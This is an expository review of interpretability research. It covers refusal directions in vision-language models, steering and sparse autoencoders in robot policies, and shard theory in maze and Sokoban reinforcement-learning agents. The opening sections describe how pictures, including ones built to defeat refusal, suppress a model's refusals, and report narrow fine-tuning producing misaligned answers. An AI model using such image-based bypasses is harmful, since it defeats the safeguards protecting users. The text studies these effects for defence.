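Safety researchers care most about directions that control what a model is willing to do. Adding a picture can make a vision-language model answer a harmful request that it refuses as text. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect at three depths in each of five models, using requests that the model had refused without a picture.

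The researchers first measured how adding a harmless picture to a request changed the model's activations. This "image shift" pointed in much the same direction for every request, and pictures designed to defeat refusal pushed the activations in nearly the same direction. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 16% of the requests when a picture came with them. After the researchers subtracted the image shift from activations in the middle of the model, it refused 62%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate at 16%.

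They then computed a direction from text alone, using the difference between a model's activations on requests it refused and on requests it answered. Its cosine similarity with the image shift was positive in all 15 combinations of model and depth and averaged 0.35, an angle of about 70 degrees. Correcting the activations along the text direction raised the refusal rate with pictures by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for the image shift and −1 for a random vector. The text-derived direction therefore still affects refusals when the input includes a picture, but the effect is modest and varies widely between models and depths.

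The size of the effect is uncertain because Yin and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical phrases at the start of an answer. The phrase list counted 11% to 32% of the uncorrected answers as refusals, while a language model classified 81% to 95% of them that way. With the language model's counts, the average gain from removing the image shift fell from 41 points to 8, although removing it still beat the random vector in 13 of 15 cases. This check did not cover the text direction, so the 17 points reported for it depend on the phrase list.

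Yin and colleagues also found that the image shifts of two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, were almost at right angles, and that neither shift worked in the other model. They conclude that developers have to measure the direction separately for each model family. That is sound practical advice, but the finding doesn't show that the two models work differently. Separately trained networks have no common coordinate system, so the same mechanism could easily lie along different directions in each.

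In this experiment, the words of the request were enough to trigger a refusal. A model may also need to refuse because of what a picture shows, even when the words are harmless. *Steering to Say No* (2026) states that pictures contribute only weakly to refusal under ordinary steering, and it adds a training term to strengthen their contribution. The paper uses this claim to motivate its own method, so the claim is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Still, a direction derived from text could restore refusals that a picture had suppressed, yet fail to produce one when only the picture is harmful.

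The evidence on broader misbehaviour comes from models' answers rather than their activations. *Emergent Misalignment* had shown that training a text model on flawed code could make it hostile in other contexts. In a similar experiment, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers trained vision-language models on a narrow set of images of faces. With a moderately large number of adjustable weights, the models scored 70.7 for misaligned answers to questions about images and 41.2 on text questions. With the smallest number, they scored 39.1 on images and 1.2 on text, close to the level before training. Testing the second version only with text would have missed the problem.

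This suggests that misbehaviour can spread beyond its training examples when those are images, but not that the same internal direction causes it in both text and images. Persona vectors, the directions for traits such as malice in chat models, don't appear to have been tested in a comparable way with images. The emotion vectors of Zeng and colleagues come closest, but they mostly change the mood of what the model depicts. In the simulator account's terms, they act on the scene and its characters, and a cheerful scene is little evidence of how an assistant will treat its user.

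### Translation or independence?

For models with an adapter, the translation of images into a space learned from text is enough to explain the successes. In nine of the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, the language model's weights stayed frozen while the adapter was trained, so every feature the language model applied to images had formed before it received any. The adapter only had to learn to produce inputs that made those features useful for writing captions.

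Three of these nine models used DINOv2, and their visual tokens were about as readable as those of the other six. DINOv2 was trained without text, but the language model was trained on text and the adapter on captions that averaged 167 words. The result shows that a network trained only on images can learn distinctions that a small adapter can translate into the language model's terms. Captions from the DINOv2 models scored 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.8 for the others, so either the translation loses some information or the encoder never captured it.

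The idea that a model translates images into text fits UniAR less well. If UniAR turned a happy picture into something like a happy sentence, the two should have similar activations, but their activations lie in separate regions. Vectors from images can also steer text, which suggests that the sharing goes both ways. But UniAR learned from text as well as pictures, and its image tokens come from an encoder trained to match language. These results show that a direction can work on inputs other than text, but not that it would have formed without text.

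## What can be read and steered inside a robot policy?

A vision-language-action model outputs robot movements, such as moving an arm towards a cup, whereas a vision-language model answers in words. Researchers can therefore use it to test how well tools developed on text models work when the output isn't text. It is a less direct test of whether the standard accounts depend on training on text, because engineers usually build it from a model that has already learned language.

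### How engineers build a vision-language-action model

Engineers start with a pretrained vision-language model. OpenVLA uses the language model Llama 2, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses Google's PaliGemma. Engineers then train the model on recorded demonstrations. Each example contains camera images, an instruction and the movement the demonstrator made next, and training reduces the difference between that movement and the model's prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) gives Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from many robots, as an example of the data. A second, smaller round of training usually adapts the policy to one robot and its tasks.

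Some developers add reinforcement learning. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, list SimpleVLA-RL as an example, but the policies they analyze learned by imitation. The shard account depends on reward, so it barely applies to their results.

An action for a single arm is typically seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and assigns a token to each bin. It then predicts seven tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words.

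π0.5 instead has a second transformer, the action expert, which reads from PaliGemma at every layer and produces 50 actions at once as continuous numbers. It learns by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Training mixes a demonstrated action sequence *a* with random noise *ε* to give *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* lies between 0 and 1, and the expert learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction.

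The form of the output affects how well sparse autoencoders work. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces activations perfectly, so researchers test whether a policy still works when they replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68% of runs. It almost never succeeded when they replaced activations at any of the first three of the four layers tested, and it succeeded in 35% of runs when they did so at the last layer, although the autoencoders captured 91% or more of the variance. π0.5 still succeeded in more than 95% of runs with the replacement.

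OpenVLA probably fails because a small error can push an action into the wrong bin, and each wrong token affects later ones. In the failed runs, the arm typically nearly stopped. The camera then kept showing the same scene, so the policy kept outputting the same tiny movement.

Grant and colleagues found the same problem in OpenVLA but not in OpenVLA-OFT, a version that keeps the Llama 2 model but predicts actions as continuous numbers. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 80% success with autoencoders inserted, compared with 95% without them. So the language model isn't the cause. The most likely cause is predicting actions as tokens, though the two versions also differ in other ways, such as how many actions they predict at once.

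Continuous outputs don't solve the problem entirely. When Grant and colleagues used an autoencoder that averages over π0.5's 50 action positions, the success rate fell from 90% to 3%, even though the reconstruction still explained over 95% of the variance. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a robot will still work. The averaging apparently removes information about whether the arm is approaching an object, holding it or letting go. But a different policy, X-VLA, did better with averaging (80%) than without it (51%).

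### Reading words in a policy that doesn't speak

The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into words, relies on a readable output vocabulary, which motor commands lack. The activations in π0.5's action expert produce coordinates, and OpenVLA's action tokens are bin numbers. Knowing that a layer favours bin 143 doesn't tell a researcher that the robot is about to grasp a cup. Jin and colleagues add that interpretations are also harder to check. A changed word is easy to read, but a single changed movement could be noise, so researchers have to run the whole task to see whether it matters.

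Häon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reading the weights of the language model inside the policy. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum,

MLP(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. They multiplied each *w*ᵢ by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores, then looked at the highest-scoring tokens.

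They applied this to π0, the predecessor of π0.5. One neuron's top tokens included "tough", "strength" and "toughest". Another neuron's top tokens were first names such as "javier", "jorge" and "alberto". They took ten random neurons from each layer and counted how many had at least four related tokens among their top 30. The share was about the same in π0 as in PaliGemma before any robot training. Action tokens also appeared in every layer, most often in the last.

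The researchers steered a policy by choosing a group of neurons associated with related words and fixing their activations at a high value. In simulation, they compared "fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, and up to 149% further in some settings. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant at p < 0.001, but effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so the effect was large in some settings and absent or slightly reversed in at least one. The 28% difference doesn't measure how far either group moved the arm from its normal behaviour.

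In a second simulation, neurons for "up" chosen only from the first half of the network had almost no effect, while those chosen only from the second half had nearly as much effect as those chosen from all layers.

They also tested a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. They first trained the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, split equally among low, medium and high paths, all with the same instruction. Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten runs and had more effect than adding "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" neurons made little difference.

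A speed test with a toy seal gave a similar pattern. The "slow" group, which included neurons for "safe", reduced the predicted speed, and the "fast" group had little effect. But the arm carried out only the unsteered actions in this test, so the result covers only the policy's predictions along its normal path. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. Or both successful edits may simply have made the policy move less. Random neurons didn't have this effect, though, so the choice of neurons mattered.

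Jin and colleagues tried the same method on π0.5, using neurons for "red" and "yellow" and an arm that could approach chips of either colour. The arm didn't consistently move towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked much better. This limits the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because the test used a different policy and tried to steer where the arm went rather than how it moved.

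### Using events instead of words

Jin and colleagues propose identifying features by what the robot is doing when the features change. They record the gripper's path and find the fewest points that closely approximate it when joined by straight lines. These points often fall at moments such as a grasp or a release, and a run usually has four to seven of them. They then group similar moments from different runs of a task, using the camera images, the gripper's position and state, and how much of the run has passed. They keep the groups that occur in at least half the runs.

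The next step scores every active feature of a sparse autoencoder against these events. For each event, the researchers take the feature's activation *z* from five steps before to five steps after and compare it with a template *q*, which is a brief peak, a step up or a step down:

score = max(0, Σ *q*(*δ*) *z*(*t* + *δ*)), for *δ* from −5 to 5.

Each template is centred on zero, so a feature that switches on when the gripper closes scores highly, while one that stays at the same level scores zero, however active it is. A vision-language model also writes a short label for each OpenVLA event, but the ranking doesn't use these labels.

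Finally, they switch off one high-scoring feature at a time and run the tasks again. In OpenVLA's last layer, this lowered success by 19 percentage points on average. Switching off features chosen only for high activity lowered it by 4 to 5 points, and switching off random features made no difference. So the timing of a feature's activity carries information that its average level doesn't.

In π0.5, switching off a single PaliGemma feature lowered the average success rate across the four groups of LIBERO tasks by at most about 5 points. In the action expert, almost any highly active feature was essential, and switching one off usually reduced success to near zero, so the event scores add little there. The chosen features also don't seem task-specific, since weakening one harmed performance on another task about as much as on the task used to select it.

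Another comparison raises doubts about how special the autoencoder's features are, because a direction found by principal component analysis, a much simpler method, had almost as large an effect. The researchers changed π0.5's last expert layer by the same amount along different directions. Success fell from 99% to 77% for an event feature, to 79.5% for the principal component analysis direction, and to 89% for a random direction.

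Amplifying a feature sometimes changed a movement without making the task fail. In two simulated tasks, raising a single feature to 1.5 times its normal value made the arm lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, and every run still succeeded. One of these features came from a random sample, which casts some doubt on the ranking. In a later test with another feature and new starting positions, the lift increased by only 0.9 cm. Amplifying that feature didn't increase the lift when the instruction had nothing to do with the bowl. The feature seems to adjust a movement already under way and can't be relied on to start one.

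### How much do the picture and the instruction matter?

Grant and colleagues studied five vision-language-action models and ACT, a smaller policy without language, in more than 420,000 runs. Most runs took place in four simulated benchmarks, and a few used a real UR10e arm. In one experiment, they replaced the instruction with an empty one. They compared "object" tasks, in which the scene usually shows what to do, with "goal" tasks, in which the same scene allows several goals. The table gives success rates.

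| Policy | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

They conclude that vision dominates and that language matters mainly when the scene leaves the goal open. The table supports a weaker version of this. When the scene makes the goal clear, OpenVLA-OFT barely needs the instruction, but with an empty instruction π0.5 loses about two thirds of its success and SmolVLA loses all of it. A policy might also fail on an empty instruction just because that input is unusual.

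The policies also miss parts of an instruction's meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The training demonstrations presumably included few examples of doing nothing in response to an instruction, so the policy may have had no chance to learn what "don't" requires. A researcher looking for the robot's equivalent of a refusal direction might find no refusal behavior for such a direction to control.

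Another of their experiments does not separate the influence of vision from that of language. With no instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of the goal tasks. When the researchers inserted PaliGemma activations recorded under the correct instruction, success rose to 80%. They attribute this rise to the visual pathway, but PaliGemma processes both the picture and the words, so the inserted activations may have helped by restoring the missing instruction.

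Grant and colleagues also looked for the source of a well-known weakness in π0.5, whose success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when other researchers moved the objects in LIBERO. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the policy attempted another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5's movements resembled those of the first task more than those of the second. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates and doesn't adjust them to the scene.

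The 99.6% needs careful reading because the researchers overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every action position. After the last layer, little remains except to convert the activations into movements, so this is close to playing back a recording of the output. The arm would probably repeat the old movement whatever the earlier layers represent. For example, when the researchers moved an object by 10 to 15 cm, the real arm with inserted activations went to the old position in all 50 trials, but the unmodified policy went to the new one. The tests that moved objects without altering π0.5's activations are better evidence that it relies on familiar positions.

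Grant and colleagues also write that grounding, the link between words and the right things in the scene, is intact and "over 99% decodable", so the failures must arise later, in the action pathway. But the probes behind this claim identified the type of prompt or the task. A probe can do this from traces of the words alone, even if the policy doesn't represent where the named object is. To show that grounding survives, a probe would have to locate that object after someone had moved it. The paper also cites researchers who attribute the failures to changes in the visual encoder during training, and these probes can't rule that out.

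They have better evidence that the instruction takes effect in the language model. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and edited the activations at those positions. In π0.5, adding a single direction near the start of PaliGemma led to the chosen goal in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 for the true instruction and 6 for a random direction. In SmolVLA, inserting activations into the action expert often made the arm reach for the wrong place, while inserting them into the language model more often made it stall. This fits the idea that the language model selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement.

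### Is a single direction enough?

The edit that restored π0.5's goal used a single direction, calculated from runs of the same task with the true instruction. In SmolVLA, a single direction succeeded in none of 150 runs, but a separate correction for each word position succeeded in 26 of 50. GR00T and X-VLA also responded to separate corrections, although X-VLA's had to cover image positions too. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded.

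Some quantities may need more than one direction because they vary in several ways. A gripper's position has three coordinates, and no single number can describe it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore allows each feature to occupy a small block of directions. A block-sparse featurizer rewrites an activation *x* as

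*x* ≈ Σ *z*₍g₎ *D*₍g₎,

where *z*₍g₎ is a short list of numbers, *D*₍g₎ contains the same number of directions, and only a few blocks are active at once. With one direction per block, this becomes an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The difference is easiest to see with a helix. An ordinary autoencoder divides the curve into many pieces with a feature for each, while one block of three directions can hold the whole curve.

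Both kinds were trained on about 52 million activations from the policy MolmoAct2. Individual blocks usually gave more accurate readings of variables such as gripper position than single numbers did, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more. Part of this advantage comes from size, since a block of three numbers can hold more information than one number.

Their steering test gives a fairer comparison. The researchers showed MolmoAct2 two objects at opposite ends of a table and searched for the smallest set of features that made it reach for the wrong one. They then tested these sets on new scenes. Recovery is the effect of the chosen features divided by the effect of copying over all the relevant activations.

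| Where they edited | Single directions used | Recovery | Three-direction blocks used | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name, layer 3 | 3.5 | 82% | 2.2 (6.5 directions) | 84% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 36.3 | 97% | 20.4 (61 directions) | 85% |
| The action readout, layer 23 | 1 | 98% | 1 (3 directions) | 99.7% |

Blocks needed fewer features than single directions in two of the three places but more directions in all three, and single directions did better on the image patches. Single directions are therefore enough for switching between two objects, and just before the action one was nearly sufficient. This test measures the predicted movement and has only two choices, so it doesn't show that one direction could move the gripper to any chosen point. Blocks should help most with that task, which agrees with Joseph and colleagues' finding that steering a ball's direction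 of motion in video encoders took many directions.

### Does the policy think in language-model concepts?

Häon and colleagues take their steering results as evidence that the policy retains concepts from its pretraining and connects them to control. The fact that neurons for "low" lower the arm suggests, but may not prove, that the policy thinks "low" when it moves low. The best support comes from their penguin experiment, where the demonstrations with low paths never came with the word "low", so some link between the word and the movement must have come from earlier training or formed without a label.

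The rival explanation is that these neurons are mostly left over from earlier training. Word-like neurons were about as common before robot training as after it, and further training on one robot mainly changed the neurons' action tokens. Training on demonstrations creates little pressure to erase a neuron that doesn't help with the robot's task, such as one for Spanish names, so the presence of a readable neuron is poor evidence that the policy uses it. Steering shows that forcing a neuron to be highly active can affect the arm, but not that the neuron is active when the arm moves low without steering.

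Researchers could test this by recording the "low" neurons during unsteered runs and then switching them off. If the neurons become active before low movements and the policy can no longer make such movements without them, they are part of how it works. If the policy moves low just as well without them, that would support the leftover explanation, though not conclusively, because other neurons might compensate for the missing ones.

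Both explanations may be partly true. The goal edits in PaliGemma suggest that π0.5 uses representations of the instruction to choose a task, as expected of a model that receives instructions in words. Control of the movement may depend more on features learned from robot data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* traces one such feature, for recovering from failure, to the robot recordings. Masking fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens removed the behaviour.

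A policy trained without a language model would better distinguish these explanations. Engineers could train one from random weights on the same demonstrations, identifying each task by a number instead of an instruction, and look for directions that control height or speed. If such directions had similar effects, robot data would be enough to produce them, and the words would only be labels. If they were missing or much weaker, pretraining on language would probably be responsible for the directions in the original policy. The event-based method of Jin and colleagues suits this experiment because it doesn't need a vocabulary to find features.

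ACT comes closest among the policies studied here. It combines an image network trained on labelled photographs with a transformer that predicts movements for two arms, and it receives no instructions. When Grant and colleagues inserted activations from one of its two tasks into the other, its actions stayed bit-for-bit identical. Their edit had no effect at the place they chose, so the 0% they report doesn't mean that ACT can't be steered. When they covered one part of the image, success fell from 100% to 10% on one task and from 78% to 20% on the other. This shows that ACT relies on seeing that part of the table, but not whether it has directions for "low" or "slow". Agents trained by reward in mazes also work without language, but they have no arm to raise or slow down.

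## Does the shard account need language models at all?

The shard account is about what reward does to a network. The robot policies can't test it because they learned by copying people, but agents that learn from reward to solve mazes and puzzles can. These agents never read text or predict tokens, and the best-studied ones have no attention layers. If the shard account describes them well, it doesn't depend on text, next-token prediction or the transformer.

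### What the account assumes

According to CHAI's summary, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and similar situations later bring them back. Several such influences can be active at once and can conflict.

In an artificial network, the training algorithm assigns the credit. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. A basic policy-gradient algorithm then changes the weights *θ* by

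Δ*θ* = *α* · *A* · ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave to that action, *A* measures how much better things went than expected, and *α* sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the change in weights that would make the action more probable in that situation. If an agent finds cheese in the top-right corner, this may strengthen a tendency to approach cheese, a tendency to head for the corner, or both, because both led to the reward.

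The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input and need not represent it. Turner draws a strong conclusion from this, quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023). He argues that reward has the effect of "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", and that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward itself above all else.

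Fuller versions of the account distinguish shards from the planner they influence. Pope and Turner give the example of a baby with a "juice-shard". If recalling juice has often led the baby to choose a plan that ended in juice, reinforcement strengthens the habit of recalling juice in similar situations. The shard thus steers the planner toward plans that involve juice, without doing any planning itself. According to *Shard Theory*, large networks could also contain shards so sophisticated that we can usefully model them as negotiating with each other.

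None of this mentions text or transformers. Some supporters go further and claim that architecture makes little difference, so a large transformer and a large convolutional network would end up with similar values if both had the same experiences in the same order. This claim is controversial, and the experiments below can't settle it because none trains two architectures on the same experiences.

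*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging the account's claims separately. This is sensible, particularly since nobody has precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for finding one in a network. The maze experiments bear mainly on whether a trained agent has several goals that depend on the situation, and whether its history of reward predicts when each goal is active.

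### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen convolutional networks to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The networks have no memory. At every step, the network receives a small colour picture of the whole maze and chooses one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. During training, the cheese was always in a square region at the top right, and the size of this region differed between networks.

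Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In a few mazes it reached neither.

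To find out whether these choices followed a pattern, they tried to predict the mouse's choice in about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They used three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The predictions were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors.

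Supporters of the shard account care most about the effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese. An agent that only tried to earn its reward quickly would be influenced by the number of steps to the cheese, not by its distance through walls. But after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, the mouse was still more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began. In a second set of 10,000 runs, however, this distance did not improve prediction in some of the regressions, as he and his colleagues reported in the comments on their earlier blog post about the work (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*). The effect is probably real, since it mostly recurs in more than a dozen of the other networks, but the evidence for it is weaker than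 the evidence for the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

The cheese attracts the mouse more strongly when it lies near the corner, where the mouse was rewarded in training. This fits the shard account, on which an influence should be stronger in situations like the ones that built it. Turner and colleagues also argue that the corner goal is hard to reconcile with the view that training selects a goal that earns the most reward. Reaching the top-right region was never enough to earn the reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there, yet the network learned to head for that region anyway. A commenter replied that hardly anyone holds such a strong form of that view, since it would predict that networks just memorize their training mazes.

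Critics also point out that several distances can affect an agent's choices without the agent having several goals. A shopper who weighs price against quality doesn't necessarily contain a price-shard and a quality-shard. The mouse's choices might follow from a single function that scores squares by distance and position. To tell which is the case, researchers need to look inside the network and see whether they can change one goal without changing the other.

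### Editing the mouse's goal

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that lines up with the maze, so the top left of the grid corresponds to the top left of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that had high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

They then replaced the activations of these eleven channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should change the mouse's behavior only when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the position differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

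Turner and colleagues got a less impressive result from another measure, the change in the mouse's move probabilities averaged over all squares in 30 mazes. The average was 1.26% when the cheese's position differed and 0.88% when it was the same. They had expected a bigger gap, but an average over the whole maze includes many squares where the cheese hardly affects the mouse.

They could also redirect the mouse by hand. In one of the eleven channels, they set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. To measure how often, Mini and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the *n* moves on the direct path to a square and took the *n*th root:

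(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The root makes long and short paths comparable. With the cheese removed, the average over all squares in 13×13 mazes was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. This difference compounds over a path. On a path of ten moves with these values, the chance of going straight to the target would be about 1.3% with one channel and 2.6% with eleven.

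The averages still overstate the control the researchers had, because the mouse tends to walk towards the top right even without editing, and squares on the way there count as successes. For the largest mazes, the researchers guessed that editing would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Real cheese placed on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of their edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

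The researchers also changed the mouse's behaviour with a cheese vector, the difference between the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. A similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Both edits worked at the same time without interfering, which is some evidence that the two goals rely on partly separate machinery.

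However, each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't keep it away from the corner. If each vector measured the strength of a desire, we would expect adding it to strengthen the desire and subtracting it to weaken it.

The method relies heavily on convolution. The channels of a convolutional network keep the layout of the picture, so a researcher can choose a target by its position in the picture. A transformer can store a position in a form that doesn't look like a map. The shard account may apply to both kinds of network, but these edits were easy because the network was convolutional.

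### A desire or a belief?

A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55, the one the researchers edited most, should count as part of the mouse's motivation. The channel may only encode where the network takes the cheese to be. Editing it would then change the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, not its desire for the cheese.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. Any motivation must consist of parts that aren't motivations themselves, so it's unsurprising that one part records a location. Another reply was that the channels aren't interchangeable. Channels 42, 55 and 88 each respond to the cheese's location, but editing channel 42 has a very different effect from editing the others, and seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel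 may therefore start a slightly different computation that leads to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

The critic accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but said that beliefs and values still differ in practice, because changing the beliefs of an agent that makes complicated plans won't lead to predictable behaviour, whereas changing its values might. The researcher agreed and said that controlling advanced systems this way wasn't the main aim.

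The critic seems right about the channels. Subtracting the cheese vector also acts as if it hid the cheese from the network. A vector taken from one maze works in another only if the cheese is in or near the same place, and adding the vector does nothing, as we would expect if the network already fully detected the cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector makes the mouse behave exactly as if there were no cheese, but in others the mouse behaves differently, so hiding the cheese can't be the whole explanation.

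Later experiments on the same network provide better evidence of a context-triggered influence than the edits to the channels, because they separate information about the cheese from its influence on the mouse. In mazes without inner walls, probes could detect the cheese in almost every layer wherever the mouse was, but the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was fairly close to it. A mouse that simply wanted cheese would have gone to it from anywhere, since nothing else in the maze earned a reward. However, the study was small and used an unusual kind of maze, and a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

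### Plans in a box-pushing agent

The maze agent doesn't need to think far ahead. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless move can make the level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DRC, a recurrent convolutional network that learned the game from reward alone. It has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before every move. It is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

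In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a DRC agent had learned to plan despite its model-free training. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those evaluations influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the agent's activations at each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent had already computed much of what it would later do. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent first planned a route that looked good but was blocked, then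 replaced it with a longer one. They also report that they could steer the agent by altering these plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar DRC agent and found that they could read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly show a future path. For instance, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Separate channels hold moves for the near and the more distant future, so the agent can plan two pushes across the same square at different times.

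To test whether the agent needs these channels to remember its plan, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the current picture. This cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The first test erased the memory of more channels, but erasing it in only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

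They could also change the agent's next move by editing the channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movements produced the intended move in 88.1% of 10,000 cases. Editing through probes, as earlier researchers had done, worked in 82.5% of cases for boxes but only 20.7% for the agent's own movements.

The weights show how the plan grows. The first layers mark a few squares next to each box and each target. Small sets of weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two ends meet. Walls produce negative values. When a path runs into a wall, these values spread back along the path and delete its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

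Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from this description that if these weights build the path, strengthening them should help the agent hold on to longer paths. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied the weights by 1.4. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points. This is one of the mechanistic account's most complete explanations of how a trained agent chooses its actions, and the network involves no text, next-token prediction or attention.

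### Does a planner have shards?

Parts of the Sokoban agent resemble what the shard account describes. Training on reward produced the planning machinery, although the designers never specified a planner. Pieces of a path compete and the stronger one wins, much as shards are supposed to bid against each other. The weights for continuing straight are also larger than those for turning, which gives the agent a small, unintended bias toward straight paths.

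But these pieces are parts of a search, and all serve the same goal of getting boxes onto targets. The maze agent had a cheese goal and a corner goal that could conflict, but nobody has reported such a pair in the Sokoban agent. The same weights extend every path on every board, so they look more like a general method than an influence that is active only in certain situations.

The account can accommodate this, since its fuller versions include a planner. Some supporters also expect shards that pursue a goal consistently to gain control over those that don't, so an agent with many shards might come to look as if it had a single goal. This makes the account hard to test here, because it would be compatible with both many conflicting influences and one dominant planner.

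The Sokoban studies were also unlikely to reveal conflicting goals. In the maze, researchers discovered the corner goal because they moved the cheese from its training location. They could run a similar test in Sokoban by training an agent on levels whose targets are always on the right, then moving the targets. If the agent still started some of its paths there, its planner would have learned a second goal from its history of reward. If every path started from a target, planning would have kept the agent from making the maze agent's mistake.

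### Would a model-based learner have them?

DreamerV3, a widely used learner, has a separate component for predicting consequences. According to PyTorch's documentation, this component, called a world model, turns observations into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. It then generates imagined sequences of events. An actor network learns from these to choose actions, and a critic network learns to estimate future reward.

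In a discussion of the maze results, a critic of the shard account suggested that DreamerV3 would behave differently from the original maze agent, which had found the cheese in 69% of mazes with a decision square. The critic offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3 would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. The critic also expected any failures to follow a different pattern.

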